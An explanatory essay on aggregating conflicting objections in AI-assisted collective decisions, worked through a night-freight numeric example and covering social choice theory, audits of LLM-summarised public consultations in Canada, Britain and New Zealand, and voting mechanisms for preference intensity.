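# How an AI should weigh conflicting objections when it makes or recommends collective decisions

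## The problem, with an example in numbers

A collective decision is a choice that binds a whole group, such as a tax or a bus timetable. Group members usually want different things, and social choice theory, a field that economists, philosophers and computer scientists share, studies the rules that turn their preferences into one outcome. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do part of this work. They face a problem that predates computers, which is that an option can bring a small benefit to many people and a heavy loss to a few. Whoever chooses must then decide how far the number of people who benefit makes up for the size of the loss to the others.

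An AI can play three roles in such a decision. It can allocate resources itself. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, for example, worked with the Pittsburgh charity 412 Food Rescue on an algorithm that matches donated food with recipient organisations. It can also recommend a policy and leave the choice to people. In 2022 DeepMind described a system that devised a rule for sharing the proceeds of an investment game, and a majority of the players voted for that rule over rival ones. Finally, it can mediate. The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind presented in 2024, reads what the members of a small group have written about a political question and drafts statements that the whole group might endorse. A mediator influences the decision through which of many possible drafts people read, and this is harder to spot than a recommendation, which officials can turn down.

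Each role involves some rule for combining people's views, whether or not anyone chose it. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that this is true of chatbot training. People compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a second model to those comparisons, then use its scores to train the chatbot further. The method assumes that all the comparisons reflect one true standard. When people disagree, it still merges their views, in a way that Conitzer and colleagues call "rather intransparent or flawed". Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, find that the people affected also have conflicting preferences about other stages of development, from selecting data to choosing the training objective, and that developers usually combine these preferences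 implicitly or not at all.

### Night freight in a city

Suppose a city asks an AI whether lorries may use a certain road at night. Of the 100 residents affected, eighty live away from the road and would get cheaper deliveries, while twenty live on it and would hear the lorries. The city could leave things as they are, open the road all night, open it for limited hours, or allow a few lorries and pay to insulate the houses. The table shows what each resident would gain or lose.

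| Option | Each of the 80 away from the route | Each of the 20 on the route |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 0 |
| Full night route | +3 | −6 |
| Limited hours | +1.5 | −1 |
| Small route with insulation | +0.8 | +0.5 |

"No change" is the status quo, meaning what happens if the city adopts none of the other options. Gains and losses are measured from it, so its row holds only zeros. The choice of baseline affects who can complain of a loss. If lorries had used the road every night for years, the full route would be the status quo, and closing the road would bring a gain of 6 to each resident on it and a loss of 3 to each of the eighty others. The nights under each option would be the same as before, but the eighty would now be the people with a loss to complain of.

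Intensity is how much a person gains or loses from an option, not which option they prefer. A diffuse gain is a small benefit to each of many people, like the cheaper deliveries. An objection is a stakeholder's stated reason for rejecting an option, which is different from ranking it low. Each of the eighty ranks the small route third out of four, but none of them can point to a loss, because it leaves them all slightly better off than they are now. A resident who writes that lorries under her window would wake her children every night has given a reason for rejecting the full route. "Stakeholder" here means anyone whose interests the decision affects, the broad sense that Bachmann and colleagues also use. The children are stakeholders too, and as Conitzer and colleagues note, someone else may have to speak for them.

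The example assumes that one point means the same amount of benefit on the road as across town, and that the step from 0 to 1 is worth as much as the step from 5 to 6. Economists and philosophers dispute whether anyone can compare gains between people in this way.

### What a majority vote picks

Between two options, majority rule chooses the one that more people prefer. With several options, it chooses the one that beats each of the others in a separate vote, if one exists. Here that option is the full night route. It gives each of the eighty more than any other option does, so it wins by 80 to 20 in separate votes against no change, limited hours, and the small route.

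This is a reasonable way to decide. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that, for a choice between two options, majority rule is the only rule with five properties. It treats all voters alike and both options alike. Extra support never turns a winner into a loser, and the rule always produces a result, even if that result is a tie. The fifth property is that each voter states only which option is better, or that neither is. Balinski and Laraki (2015) attack this last property in *Majority Measures*, and they point out that May himself acknowledged in a footnote that one could question its realism.

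Like a comparison, a full ranking doesn't show how much better or worse one option is than another. The eighty rank the options in the order full route, limited hours, small route, no change. The twenty put the small route first, then no change, then limited hours, and the full route last. If each resident on the road lost 1.2 points under the full route instead of 6, they would still rank it last, just below limited hours. If they lost 60, the ranking would again be the same. A city that collects only rankings therefore gets the same ballots whether the full route is a slight nuisance or makes the street unlivable, and the majority vote opens the road all night in both cases.

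Measured gains, which economists call cardinal, preserve the difference. Grades such as "very good" or "poor" lie somewhere between rankings and measured gains, because they put every option on a shared scale but the steps need not be equal. Balinski and Laraki use grades to show how far a majority vote can differ from an electorate's overall opinion. In their example, 40 per cent of voters grade candidate A very good, 36 per cent acceptable and 24 per cent poor. For candidate B the shares are 36, 34 and 30 per cent, so A has more of the top grade and less of the bottom one. B can still win with 60 per cent of the vote if 36 per cent of voters find B very good and A acceptable, and another 24 per cent find B acceptable and A poor. Everyone in that majority places B only one step above A, while 30 per cent of the electorate find A very good and B poor, the widest gap the scale allows. With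 the same totals distributed differently among the voters, A can win with 60 per cent. The example is convincing only if one voter's "very good" can mean the same as another's, but that is a weaker assumption than the freight table needs.

Rankings also have a more famous weakness. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the early 1950s that, with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting three modest conditions. If everyone prefers A to B, the group must too; the group's order of A and B must depend only on how people order those two; and no one person may dictate the result. Some rules relax the second condition, but they can pick different winners from the same rankings. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters in which three well-known methods produce three different winners. This problem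 doesn't arise in the freight case, because eighty people share one ranking and majority votes therefore produce a consistent order, but the other twenty still lose 6 points each. Arrow's theorem doesn't settle how much a strong preference should count against a weak one, and a city that avoids the theorem by switching to measured gains still has to decide that.

### Dahl's intensity problem

The political scientist Robert Dahl gave the question its usual form in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956). In passages quoted by Balinski and Laraki, he asks whether the majority principle still makes sense when a minority prefers its option "much more passionately than the majority prefers a contrary alternative". Dahl supposed that this, if anything, was the modern analogue of the tyranny James Madison had feared. He wanted a rule that let a minority veto the majority's choice only where the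 majority was relatively apathetic and the minority relatively intense. According to Casella and Sanchez's *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences* (2020), he concluded that no such rule was realistically available, because intensities are hard to observe, it is hard to say when the exception applies, and the American constitutional rules had other aims. He still thought people had to try, and held that "we must guess intelligently" about what others feel.

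The freight case is less clear-cut than the one Dahl had in mind. How indifferent the majority looks depends on which alternative the city compares with the full route, the majority's favourite. Compared with no change, the full route is worth 3 points to each of the eighty, so they are not apathetic. Compared with limited hours, it is worth only 1.5 points more to each of them, while each resident on the road loses another 5 points.

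In real disputes, the side with fewer people sometimes cares more in total, though probably less often than the theory might suggest. In 2016 Casella and Sanchez asked Californians how they would vote on four proposed state measures, and had each person divide 100 points among the four according to their importance. One measure would have required police to check the immigration status of people who committed an infraction and report undocumented immigrants to the federal authorities. In a sample of 306 people, 129 opposed it and 125 supported it, but the supporters had given it 4,340 points and the opponents 3,468. On the other three measures, and on all four in a second sample of 313 people, the side with more voters also had more points, so the two disagreed in only one case out of eight, where the vote was nearly tied. Because everyone gets the same 100 points, the method measures how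 people divide their concern among the issues, but not whether some people care more about all of them.

Theorists disagree about whether an intense minority should get its way where a reversal does occur. In *The "Intensity" Problem and Democratic Theory*, Kendall and Carey (1968) imagine two couples choosing between bridge, a film, music on the radio and conversation after dinner. Three of the four have mild preferences, but Mr Smith is exhausted and badly wants to sit and chat. Kendall and Carey write that some theorists would let him decide because this is fairer, since the others hardly mind, and less likely to end in a quarrel. They reject the view that strong preferences should win "just because they are intense". They also observe that Dahl gave no ethical argument for departing from majority rule and relied on the value of stability. They quote the political theorist Henry Mayo,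 who granted in 1960 that it would offend common sense and fair play if a bare majority of lukewarm people overruled passionate dissenters. But Mayo called the terms of the case artificial and thought it would arise, if at all, only with "alienated or permanent" minorities.

Mayo's exception covers many cases in a city. The twenty residents may face a bus depot next year and a waste station the year after, on the same road and with the same eighty neighbours voting. Fairness and stability are both reasons to give way to Mr Smith, but in other cases they may favour different people, because those who lose most may not be those who can make the most trouble.

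### When the few are the stronger side

Dahl worried about a minority that loses every vote, whereas the economist Mancur Olson described minorities that win in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Olson argued that a member of a large group with a common interest benefits from a successful campaign whether or not she helped, and that her own contribution will almost certainly not decide the outcome. A rational, self-interested member therefore leaves the work to others, and since the others reason the same way, nobody does it. Large groups organise only where something compels members to contribute or rewards those who do, as with a union with compulsory membership or a professional body that sells useful services. Members of a small group may act without such compulsion or rewards.

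Olson therefore concluded that the contest between organised interests is lopsided. A small industry that wants a tariff or a tax loophole will sometimes get it even if the vast majority of the population loses. He borrowed an example from the political scientist V. O. Key, who observed that the electrical utilities always had lobbyists at work while the people who paid the electricity bills had none. More recent theory supports the possibility that a minority can prevail. Ray, Eliaz and Razin (2007) model a group choosing between two options, whose members differ in how strongly they care and may declare themselves neutral to avoid a dispute. There is always an equilibrium in which the majority pushes harder and prevails. In large enough groups, under general conditions, there is also one in which the minority pushes hard enough to win despite its smaller numbers.

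In the freight case, which side is stronger depends on the procedure. Twenty neighbours with 6 points each at stake can easily meet and agree on a letter. Most of the eighty people scattered over the city, with 3 points each at stake, will not write. Olson accepted that voting takes so little effort that many people do it without considering whether it is worthwhile, so a referendum might well bring out the eighty and open the road. A call for written comments might bring twenty letters against the lorries and two or three in favour, and an AI that summarised them would report overwhelming opposition.

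An intense minority may still be unable to look after itself. In Olson's account, a group organises because it is small or because its members have a separate incentive, and strong feeling is no substitute for either. Among the groups that "suffer in silence" he counted the migrant farm labourers of his day, who had urgent interests in common but no lobby. If the twenty residents are tenants on short leases who work nights and do not know one another, they may send no letters and still lose 6 points each. An AI that judged intensity by the number or vigour of complaints would overlook these residents but not the small industry with its tariff.

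## Collecting objections without losing dissent

If an objection is lost before anyone weighs it, the rule for weighing objections makes no difference to the person who raised it. This happens easily in a large consultation, because no one person can read every response. The British government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses, according to *Consult Evaluation* (2025) by the Incubator for AI, a government team that builds AI tools. One of its tools, Consult, analyses these responses.

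### How a consultation becomes a summary

In the usual procedure, which is older than AI, analysts read a sample of the responses and list the themes that recur, such as "noise" or "delivery costs". They then tag every response with the themes it mentions, count the tags and write a summary. Newer tools use large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind current chatbots, for much of the work, but they keep the same steps, and dissent can disappear at each of them.

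Some dissent never arrives. Scassa, in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, points out that short deadlines favour people with time and resources. Tenants on short leases beside the freight route may have neither. Staff may also filter what does arrive. In New Zealand, parliamentary staff check that submissions are relevant and not defamatory or insulting before committees consider them, according to RNZ's *How and why artificial intelligence is being used to process your submissions*. A relevance check may exclude people who reject the question. If the city asks which hours would suit night lorries best and a resident answers that there should be no lorries, a model may class her reply as off-topic.

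The list of themes limits what the later steps can record. The UK Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes a review in which staff may remove themes "deemed unimportant from a policy perspective". An objection without a theme cannot appear in the counts. Even a tagged objection may lose its force, because the tag records the topic but not the reason. "The lorries will wake my children every night" and "I suppose it will be a bit louder" can both end up under "noise".

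The summary then tends to weight themes by how often they appear. When the Incubator for AI tested whether Consult's errors changed the ranking of themes, it left out every theme that appeared in fewer than 5 per cent of responses, reasoning that rare themes affect the overall interpretation less. Suppose all 100 residents in the freight case reply, and four of them write that vibration would crack their walls. Their theme appears in only 4 per cent of responses, so this kind of test would not detect its loss.

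### An audit of Canada's AI strategy consultation

In October 2025 Canada's industry ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), asked the public what a new national AI strategy should contain. ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026) counts over 64,600 responses to 26 questions, from more than 11,300 participants. ISED used LLMs from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to find themes and classify the responses, and people checked the results. ISED called this "thorough, unbiased reporting in record time". BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* reports that ISED aimed to categorise at least 90 per cent of responses successfully but did not explain how it determined success.

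The ministry also published the raw responses, so outsiders could compare them with the report. Mahajan (2026), in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, did so for two of the eight topics: education and skills, and safe AI and public trust. After removing very short, French-language, duplicate and off-topic responses, Mahajan had 2,496 on education and 2,757 on trust. These 5,253 responses came from 2,861 people, because 2,392 of them answered on both topics.

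The method relies on embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Mahajan computed an embedding for each response and for each of the six sentences in the official summary of the topic. A participant's coverage score is the similarity between their response and the summary sentence closest to it:

c(i) = max over j of cos(eᵢ, sⱼ)

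Here eᵢ is the embedding of participant i's response, and sⱼ is the embedding of summary sentence j. The cosine, cos, is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. A participant counts as excluded if their score is more than one standard deviation below the average for the topic. The average was 0.51 for education and 0.53 for trust, and the thresholds were 0.39 and 0.42.

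As a baseline, Mahajan drew six participants at random, treated their responses as the summary, and recalculated everyone's coverage, repeating this 2,000 times. On average, the official summaries covered participants 9.1 per cent less well than these random sets on education and 8.0 per cent less well on trust. By the threshold, 421 people (16.9 per cent) counted as excluded on education and 422 (15.3 per cent) on trust.

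These people were concentrated in a few groups. Mahajan grouped similar responses into nine clusters for education and seven for trust. An LLM then read the ten most typical responses in each cluster and gave the cluster a name. The table shows the three worst-covered clusters on each topic and some of the best-covered.

| Topic | Cluster | Responses | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Critique of Educational Technology Implementation | 173 | 78.6% |
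| Education | Opposition to AI in Society | 387 | 40.3% |
| Education | Holistic Education and Community Engagement | 304 | 34.5% |
| Education | Scepticism towards AI in education | 304 | 0.7% |
| Education | Workforce Skills for Digital Economy | 335 | 0.0% |
| Trust | Distrust in technology and oversight | 193 | 88.1% |
| Trust | Trust through Transparency and Regulation | 251 | 50.2% |
| Trust | Rejection of AI and its implications | 321 | 33.0% |
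| Trust | Building Trust through Education and Regulation | 584 | 1.7% |
| Trust | Building public trust in AI | 503 | 0.0% |

Scores also depended on how people wrote. The shortest fifth of responses scored about 0.04 lower than the rest after Mahajan adjusted for other features of the text, while assertive language raised scores by about 0.02. Low scores often came from the same people. Of those who answered on both topics, 154 fell below the threshold both times, compared with about 54 expected if the two results were unrelated.

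### How much the audit proves

The overall exclusion rates are weak evidence about the quality of the summaries. In any bell-shaped distribution, about 16 per cent of values lie more than one standard deviation below the average, so a much better summary could have left just as many people below the threshold. The differences between clusters are stronger evidence, because the definition doesn't produce them. The clusters also kept the same order when Mahajan set the threshold anywhere between half a standard deviation and two.

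But the poorly covered clusters were not all dissenters, and the well-covered ones were not all supporters. "Scepticism towards AI in education" was among the best covered, while "Trust through Transparency and Regulation", which sounds close to official policy, had half its members below the threshold. Judging by their labels, two of the six worst-covered clusters are not dissenting. A safer conclusion is that the summaries missed several groups whose views were far from the summaries' wording, and that most of these groups were critical of AI.

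The random baseline is also harder to beat than it looks. Mahajan joined each person's answers to as many as three sub-questions, so six whole responses can contain more points than six sentences. They are also written in the same informal style as the other responses. A summary in official prose might score lower for these reasons alone. Mahajan also found that only 13 to 18 per cent of the key phrases in the responses reappeared in the summaries, and considers this inconsistent with good-faith compression. But each summary yielded 30 key phrases, compared with roughly 2,270 from the responses on each topic, so any summary of that length would have missed most of them.

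If a respondent writes that AI will destroy the teaching profession and the summary mentions "concerns about job displacement", the similarity score between their embeddings is only moderate, yet Mahajan accepts that the summary is a fair generalisation. The paper therefore treats a low score as a reason to investigate, not as proof that the objection was excluded. A high score doesn't show that any official considered the objection, and whether the law requires them to is a separate question.

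The ministry's summaries acknowledge dissent but change what some of the dissenters were objecting to. The six sentences on trust report "strong skepticism toward generative AI" among many respondents, who demanded strict regulation and penalties. Outside the sentences that Mahajan audited, ISED also writes that stakeholders were divided between optimism and scepticism. BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*, based on a count of keywords in the submissions, likewise describes a divided public. But according to Mahajan, people in the "distrust" cluster questioned whether anyone could hold technology companies accountable, and a demand for strict regulation assumes that someone can. In the freight case, this would be like recording a resident who doubts that the city will enforce any limit on lorries as wanting limited hours.

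The shorter web version from the ministry (ISED), *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy*, omits the sentence about scepticism. Its trust topic has three points: oversight and certification, the main risks, and compliance and public AI literacy.

It is unclear how much of this the AI caused. Mahajan blames the way language models summarise varied opinions, but officials used the models' output to draft the report, and the audit has no summary written by people alone for comparison. In *An Illusion of Consensus*, Geist (2026), a law professor, describes a similar problem in the government's account of 32 reports from its expert task force. He had ChatGPT and Perplexity summarise the same reports, and concluded that the official version left out most of the experts' disagreements about regulation. His comparison also depends on AI summaries, and the "government-speak" he complains of is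 much older than LLMs.

### Minority opinions in summaries by LLMs alone

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) reports a controlled test without officials. Researchers put each of ten questions, on subjects such as tipping, tariffs and refugees, to 300 people in the United States and had 18 LLMs summarise the answers. To score the summaries, they trained a small model on ratings from 4,500 other people, who each wrote down an opinion and rated how well a summary reflected it. The model predicts, from 0 to 1, how well a summary represents a given opinion.

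To study minority opinions, the researchers collected 1,000 new answers to each of two questions: whether the Trump administration's tariffs would help or harm the country, and how AI had changed people's lives. They identified minority opinions in two ways. First, they asked respondents whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the country, and counted those who said yes as holding a minority opinion. Second, a program selected answers whose embeddings were unusual among answers with the same stance or topic. For tariffs, it selected the most unusual tenth of each stance group.

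Answers from self-declared minorities scored lower with every model, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. For the answers that the program picked out, the average gap was 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. Across all ten original questions, the program's average gap was 0.036, compared with 0.001 for randomly chosen groups of the same size. The best and worst of the 18 models were about 0.07 apart on an overall score that averages representativeness with three other qualities. The people picked out by the two methods overlapped by less than 10 per cent, so a check that uses only one method will miss most of the minority that the other would find.

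The gaps are small but consistent, and the random groups rule out group size as the cause. However, the gaps depend on the scoring model, whose predictions of representativeness correlate with people's ratings at only about 0.5. Some minority answers were also vague, like one that called for more data on tariffs, and may be hard to match with any summary. Others were unusual but weren't objections. For example, one respondent used AI to help brew kombucha, and a summary can omit that without wronging anyone. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better or worse. Still, the test supports Mahajan's suspicion that LLMs lose some minority views even when officials play no part in it.

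### Government tools in Britain and New Zealand

Governments' own evaluations are more favourable. They mainly test whether a tool tags responses as a person would, and most come from the teams that built the tools.

The Incubator for AI evaluated Consult on a consultation about reforming health and disability benefits. For the evaluation, 125 reviewers checked the tool's tags on tens of thousands of responses. The F1 score combines the share of the correct tags that the tool found with the share of its tags that were correct. If a reviewer gives a response themes A, B and C and Consult gives it A and B, the score is 0.8. Consult averaged 0.816 when compared with a single reviewer, and reviewers left its tags unchanged for 73 per cent of responses. Two reviewers compared with each other scored lower, at 0.710. *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report* (Makinson and colleagues, 2025), an earlier evaluation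 on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, reports a score of 0.76, with no changes to 60 per cent of responses.

However, the reviewers saw Consult's tags before they decided, and people accept a plausible tag more easily than they notice a missing one. Even so, the reviewers added 19,047 tags and removed only 6,498, which suggests that Consult misses themes more often than it adds wrong ones. The comparison between reviewers is also biased in Consult's favour. Both reviewers started from Consult's tags and changed some of them, so each could easily finish closer to Consult than to the other.

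The Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute built CAT and tested it against both people who started from its output and people who worked without seeing it. Its tags scored 0.93 when people corrected them, but 0.75 when people had tagged the responses without seeing its work. It found 90 per cent of the themes on lists that people had made by editing its own list, but 75 per cent of those on lists made independently, missing 41 of 165. The tests used different data, and the team improved the tool along the way, so the reviewers' starting point may explain only part of the difference.

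The Incubator also checked Consult's performance by disability and found that it worked equally well for disabled and non-disabled respondents, with scores of 0.819 and 0.815. In both groups, reviewers judged that about 4.4 per cent of responses fitted none of the listed themes. This check was sensible, but it would not reveal whether Consult did worse with people who opposed the reform. Mahajan could compare results by opinion but not by demographic group, because the Canadian data contained no demographic information.

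In town planning, the evidence is mostly about how much time AI saves. Greater Cambridge's planning service and the University of Liverpool developed a tool called PlanAI, with funding from the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG). It summarised three consultations in 16 minutes, compared with 18.5 hours by hand, according to MHCLG's *Stress-testing an AI tool to explore its potential for faster local plans* (2026). Planning officers then tried the tool in five other authorities. MHCLG's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) reports efficiency gains of around 90 per cent there, though some authorities took two to three weeks to prepare the data and repeat the runs. In Greenwich the tool attached some comments to the wrong policies. Some early reports also failed to distinguish issues that many people had raised from issues that few had.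 MHCLG gives officers' impressions of the summaries but doesn't report how often they missed objections.

New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation (2025) has confirmed that output from its LLM prompts went into a published summary of submissions, a copy of which went to the minister. RNZ's *Government using artificial intelligence to analyse public submissions* (2024) describes a pilot that the country's Transport Ministry ran on submissions about road speeds to free staff for other work. Victoria University of Wellington's *Artificial Intelligence* outlines another trial, in which the university and three ministries tested three LLMs on consultations. These cases are evidence that governments rely on such tools, but not of how often the tools lose an objection.

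### A procedure for keeping dissent

An AI that collects objections should give each response an identifier and attach it to every theme, tag and summary sentence that draws on that response. Officials can then trace a sentence to the letters it is based on, and residents can find out how their letters were used. CAT already records a reason for each theme it creates or merges. In Greater Cambridge, respondents can check and correct an AI summary of their comment before they submit it, or opt out of AI summaries. About 5 per cent opted out in a recent consultation, and officers analysed those responses by hand.

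Rare objections need a separate list so that common themes don't crowd them out. CAT produces such a list, called "golden insights", of themes that only a few people mention but that matter for policy. In its live trials, the reviewed lists contained 749 golden insights and 480 main themes. CAT can also list themes separately for people who agree and disagree with a proposal. In the freight case, the list of rare objections would include the cracked walls, the options that would cause them, and the number of people who raised the point, which was four. Staff who remove an entry should record why, and they shouldn't remove one just because few people mentioned it. An AI that drafts compromise proposals also needs this list so that it can take the rare objections into account.

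The next step is to audit coverage by group. The groups should reflect people's opinions and how the decision affects them, as well as their demographics, so the city would compare the twenty residents on the road with the eighty elsewhere, and tenants with owners. Embedding scores can show where to look, provided that the auditors compare each group with random groups of the same size and don't rely on a threshold that always fails about a sixth of the participants. People who have not seen the AI's tags should then read the worst-scoring responses and judge whether the summary contains their objections. There is public support for such checks. When the research foundation Nesta and the Incubator for AI discussed Consult with 144 members of the public, 85 per cent called human oversight a necessary safeguard, and participants wanted more checking on sensitive and local issues, according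 to Nesta's *How does the public feel about AI analysing UK government consultation responses?*

More than three-quarters of the same participants were still worried about manipulation of the model after hearing how the Incubator planned to prevent it. One way to manipulate a consultation is to flood it with submissions. Mahajan's filter for near-identical wording removed only two responses per topic, but such a filter catches copied letters and would miss a thousand letters that an LLM had written in different words. The city therefore has to check the senders as well as the texts, for instance by asking them to confirm an address and looking for sudden bursts of submissions.

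People may sign a campaign letter because they lack the time to write their own, and coordinating in this way is not fraud. In the benefits consultation, the Incubator analysed responses from a campaign website separately from the rest. Agreement between Consult and the reviewers on these responses was low at first, at 0.46 and 0.42, but the reviewers' agreement with each other was barely higher, at 0.48. In a later round with single reviewers, the score rose to about 0.86. Analysing campaign responses separately also helps officials distinguish the number of arguments from the number of people making them. If the city receives 5,000 copies of a letter warning that lorries will crack the walls, it has one objection to investigate, and at most twenty of the senders can live on the road.

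Flooding works best where officials read only the most frequent themes. A list of distinct objections is less vulnerable, but someone could still fill it with invented ones. Officials should therefore check whether each rare objection comes from a person with something at stake. If they can't tell, they can mark the objection as unverified and still pass it on.

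## Measuring how strongly people object

Even a complete list of objections doesn't show how much each person would lose. The figures in the freight table were assumptions, but in practice an AI has to estimate them, and small errors can change the decision. Suppose it uses the sum rule, which chooses the option with the largest total of gains minus losses. Under the full night route, the eighty residents away from the road gain 240 points in all and the twenty on it lose 120, for a total of 120. Limited hours totals 100 and the small route 74, so the full route wins. But it would lose to limited hours if each resident on the road lost slightly more than 7 points instead of 6.

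### Why one person's loss is hard to compare with another's

A person's choices can show how her own losses compare with each other. A resident on the road might have to choose between limited hours for certain and a lottery with a one-in-six chance of the full route and otherwise no change. On the table's figures, she would be indifferent, because a one-in-six chance of losing 6 points is as bad as a certain loss of 1. Her indifference shows that the full route is six times as bad for her as limited hours. But she would also be indifferent if her losses were 12 and 2. Doubling all her figures changes none of her choices, so the choices she makes for herself can't show whether one of her points is worth as much as one of her neighbour's.

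The sum rule depends on being able to compare one person's figures with another's. If the twenty residents' figures should all be twice as large, the total for the full route falls from 120 to 0, and the small route wins with 84. Casella and Sanchez write that comparing intensities between people is a problem with "no fully satisfactory answer".

Refusing to compare gains and losses between people doesn't help much, because the city can then reject an option only when another is better for some people and worse for nobody. This rule eliminates the "no change" option, because everyone prefers the small route, but leaves the other three. It would leave the same three even if each resident on the road lost 60 points. Anyone who thinks that one person's loss of 60 outweighs another's gain of 3 is already comparing people, however roughly.

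### What each measure assumes

The simplest method is to ask people to rate their loss, say from 0 to 10. This assumes that everyone uses the scale the same way and that its steps are equal. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that a 5 on a five-point scale is not meaningfully five times as good as a 1. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot answers from a common set. Men rated the answers 18 per cent less toxic than women did. We can't tell from the ratings whether the men minded the answers less or reserved high toxicity scores for worse ones.

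Money comes in equal units, so a city could measure how strongly people object by asking what they would pay to get the option they want. Whitfill and Slocum collected such figures for over 25,000 pairs of chatbot answers by asking raters what they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. The raters reported that this took 6 to 10 per cent longer than just picking the better answer. The method assumes that a pound is worth the same to everyone, which is false when some people are rich and others poor.

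Suppose everyone in the freight case would pay £10 per point. Each resident on the road would pay £50 to have limited hours instead of the full route, or £1,000 in total. The eighty would pay £15 each to keep the full route, or £1,200, so the full route wins, as it does under the sum rule. If the residents on the road are rich and would pay £20 per point, they offer £2,000 and get limited hours. If they are poor and can spare only £4 per point, they offer £400. The full route would then win even if it burdened each of them by 12 points, although the sum rule would choose limited hours at that level.

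Officials can also measure harm directly, for instance in decibels, hours of broken sleep or lost rent. These measures are harder to exaggerate, don't depend on what people can pay, and include tenants who never write in. But using them assumes that equal readings mean equal losses, and the same lorry at three in the morning matters more to a family with a baby than to a nurse who works nights. Someone must also decide how many points an hour of sleep is worth, and that decision still compares one person's loss with another's, though less visibly. An LLM could predict people's answers instead of asking them, but this would add the model's own errors.

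Rescaling gives each person's worst option a score of 0, their best a score of 1, and the others scores in between. Economists have shown, as Casella and Sanchez note, that adding up these scores is the only method that satisfies a certain set of attractive conditions. The table shows the freight case after rescaling.

| Option | Each of the 80 | Each of the 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 0.92 | 18.5 |
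| Full night route | 1 | 0 | 80 |
| Limited hours | 0.5 | 0.77 | 55.4 |
| Small route with insulation | 0.27 | 1 | 41.3 |

The gap between best and worst was 3 points for each of the eighty and 6.5 for each of the twenty. Both gaps are now 1, so an original point lost by a resident on the road counts for less than half as much as one gained by a resident elsewhere. If each resident on the road lost 60 original points, the full route would still win, by 80 to 59.5. No loss could change this result, because the twenty can give limited hours at most 1 point each, which would bring its total to no more than 60.

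Whitfill and Slocum also rescale, dividing each rater's figures by the spread of that rater's figures. This does little harm in their setting, because they want to learn the developer's preferences and the raters only help to measure them. But in a public decision, a wider spread may mean that a person has more to lose, and rescaling would remove that difference.

### The incentive to exaggerate

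Another weakness of ratings is that people give up nothing by reporting a high one. Suppose the twenty truly lose 6 points each under the full route but report 8. The AI then calculates a total of 80 for the full route and 100 for limited hours, so it chooses limited hours. Each of the twenty loses 1 point instead of 6, while each of the eighty gains 1.5 instead of 3. If the twenty also report a gain of 2 from the small route instead of 0.5, its total rises to 104 and the AI chooses it, giving them their favourite option.

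The eighty can respond by reporting a gain of 5 from the full route, which brings that route's total back up to 240. If both sides keep exaggerating, anyone who answers honestly loses influence, and eventually every rating is at the top or bottom of the scale and shows only which side a person is on.

In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that if a rule picks one winner without using chance, and at least three options can win, then someone can sometimes get a better outcome by misreporting their preferences. The only exceptions are rules under which a single person always decides the result. Gibbard's version covers scores as well as rankings. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook, raises the same concern about AI training, where raters may answer strategically if they expect to benefit from how the model turns out.

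The theorem doesn't show that lying always helps, or that people know enough about each other's answers to lie effectively. It also doesn't apply to a choice between two options, where a voter under majority rule has no reason to lie. But majority rule doesn't measure how much people care. If an AI adds up reported intensities, people can gain by exaggerating even when there are only two options.

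One remedy is to charge people for their influence. In the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, anyone whose report changes the outcome pays for the loss this causes everyone else. If points are treated as money and only one resident on the road exaggerates, she would have to report a loss of more than 26 to bring about limited hours. This would reduce the other 99 people's total from 126 points under the full route to 101, so she would pay 25 to save herself 5.

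If all twenty report 8 together, limited hours wins by 100 to 80. It would still have won if any one of them had been left out, so nobody pays anything. Casella and Sanchez list this kind of collusion among the mechanism's problems, along with bankruptcy and people's unwillingness to take part. Payments also give the rich their advantage back.

### Storable votes and quadratic voting

People can also back a strong claim by giving up influence over other decisions. The economist Alessandra Casella proposed storable votes for this purpose. Suppose the city puts five questions to the same 100 residents in a year, each with two possible answers, and one of them is whether to open the road all night or for limited hours. Each resident has five votes to divide among the questions as she likes. If the twenty who want limited hours put all five of their votes on the road, they have 100 votes there.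 If the other eighty cast one vote on each question, they have 80 on the road. Limited hours wins, but the twenty have no votes left for the other four questions. If 21 of the eighty move one more vote to the road, all-night opening wins by 101 to 100.

The best way to spread one's votes is hard to work out, but ordinary voters may not need to find it. *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes*, by Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, describes laboratory tests in which people did not follow the optimal strategy but did cast more votes on decisions they cared more about. The outcomes were almost as efficient as the theory predicts.

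Under quadratic voting, each additional vote on a question costs more than the last. Casting v votes costs v² credits, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4, three cost 9 and five cost 25. Suppose a vote on the road question is worth 2 credits to a resident for every point she has at stake. A resident on the road has 5 points at stake between the full route and limited hours, so each vote is worth 10 credits to her. Her fifth vote costs 9 more credits and a sixth would cost 11, so she stops at five. Each of the eighty has 1.5 points at stake and buys 1.5 votes, if fractional votes are allowed. The full route wins by 120 votes to 100, which matches the true totals of points at stake. If each resident on the road lost 8 points under the full route instead of 6, they would buy seven votes each and win by 140 to 120.

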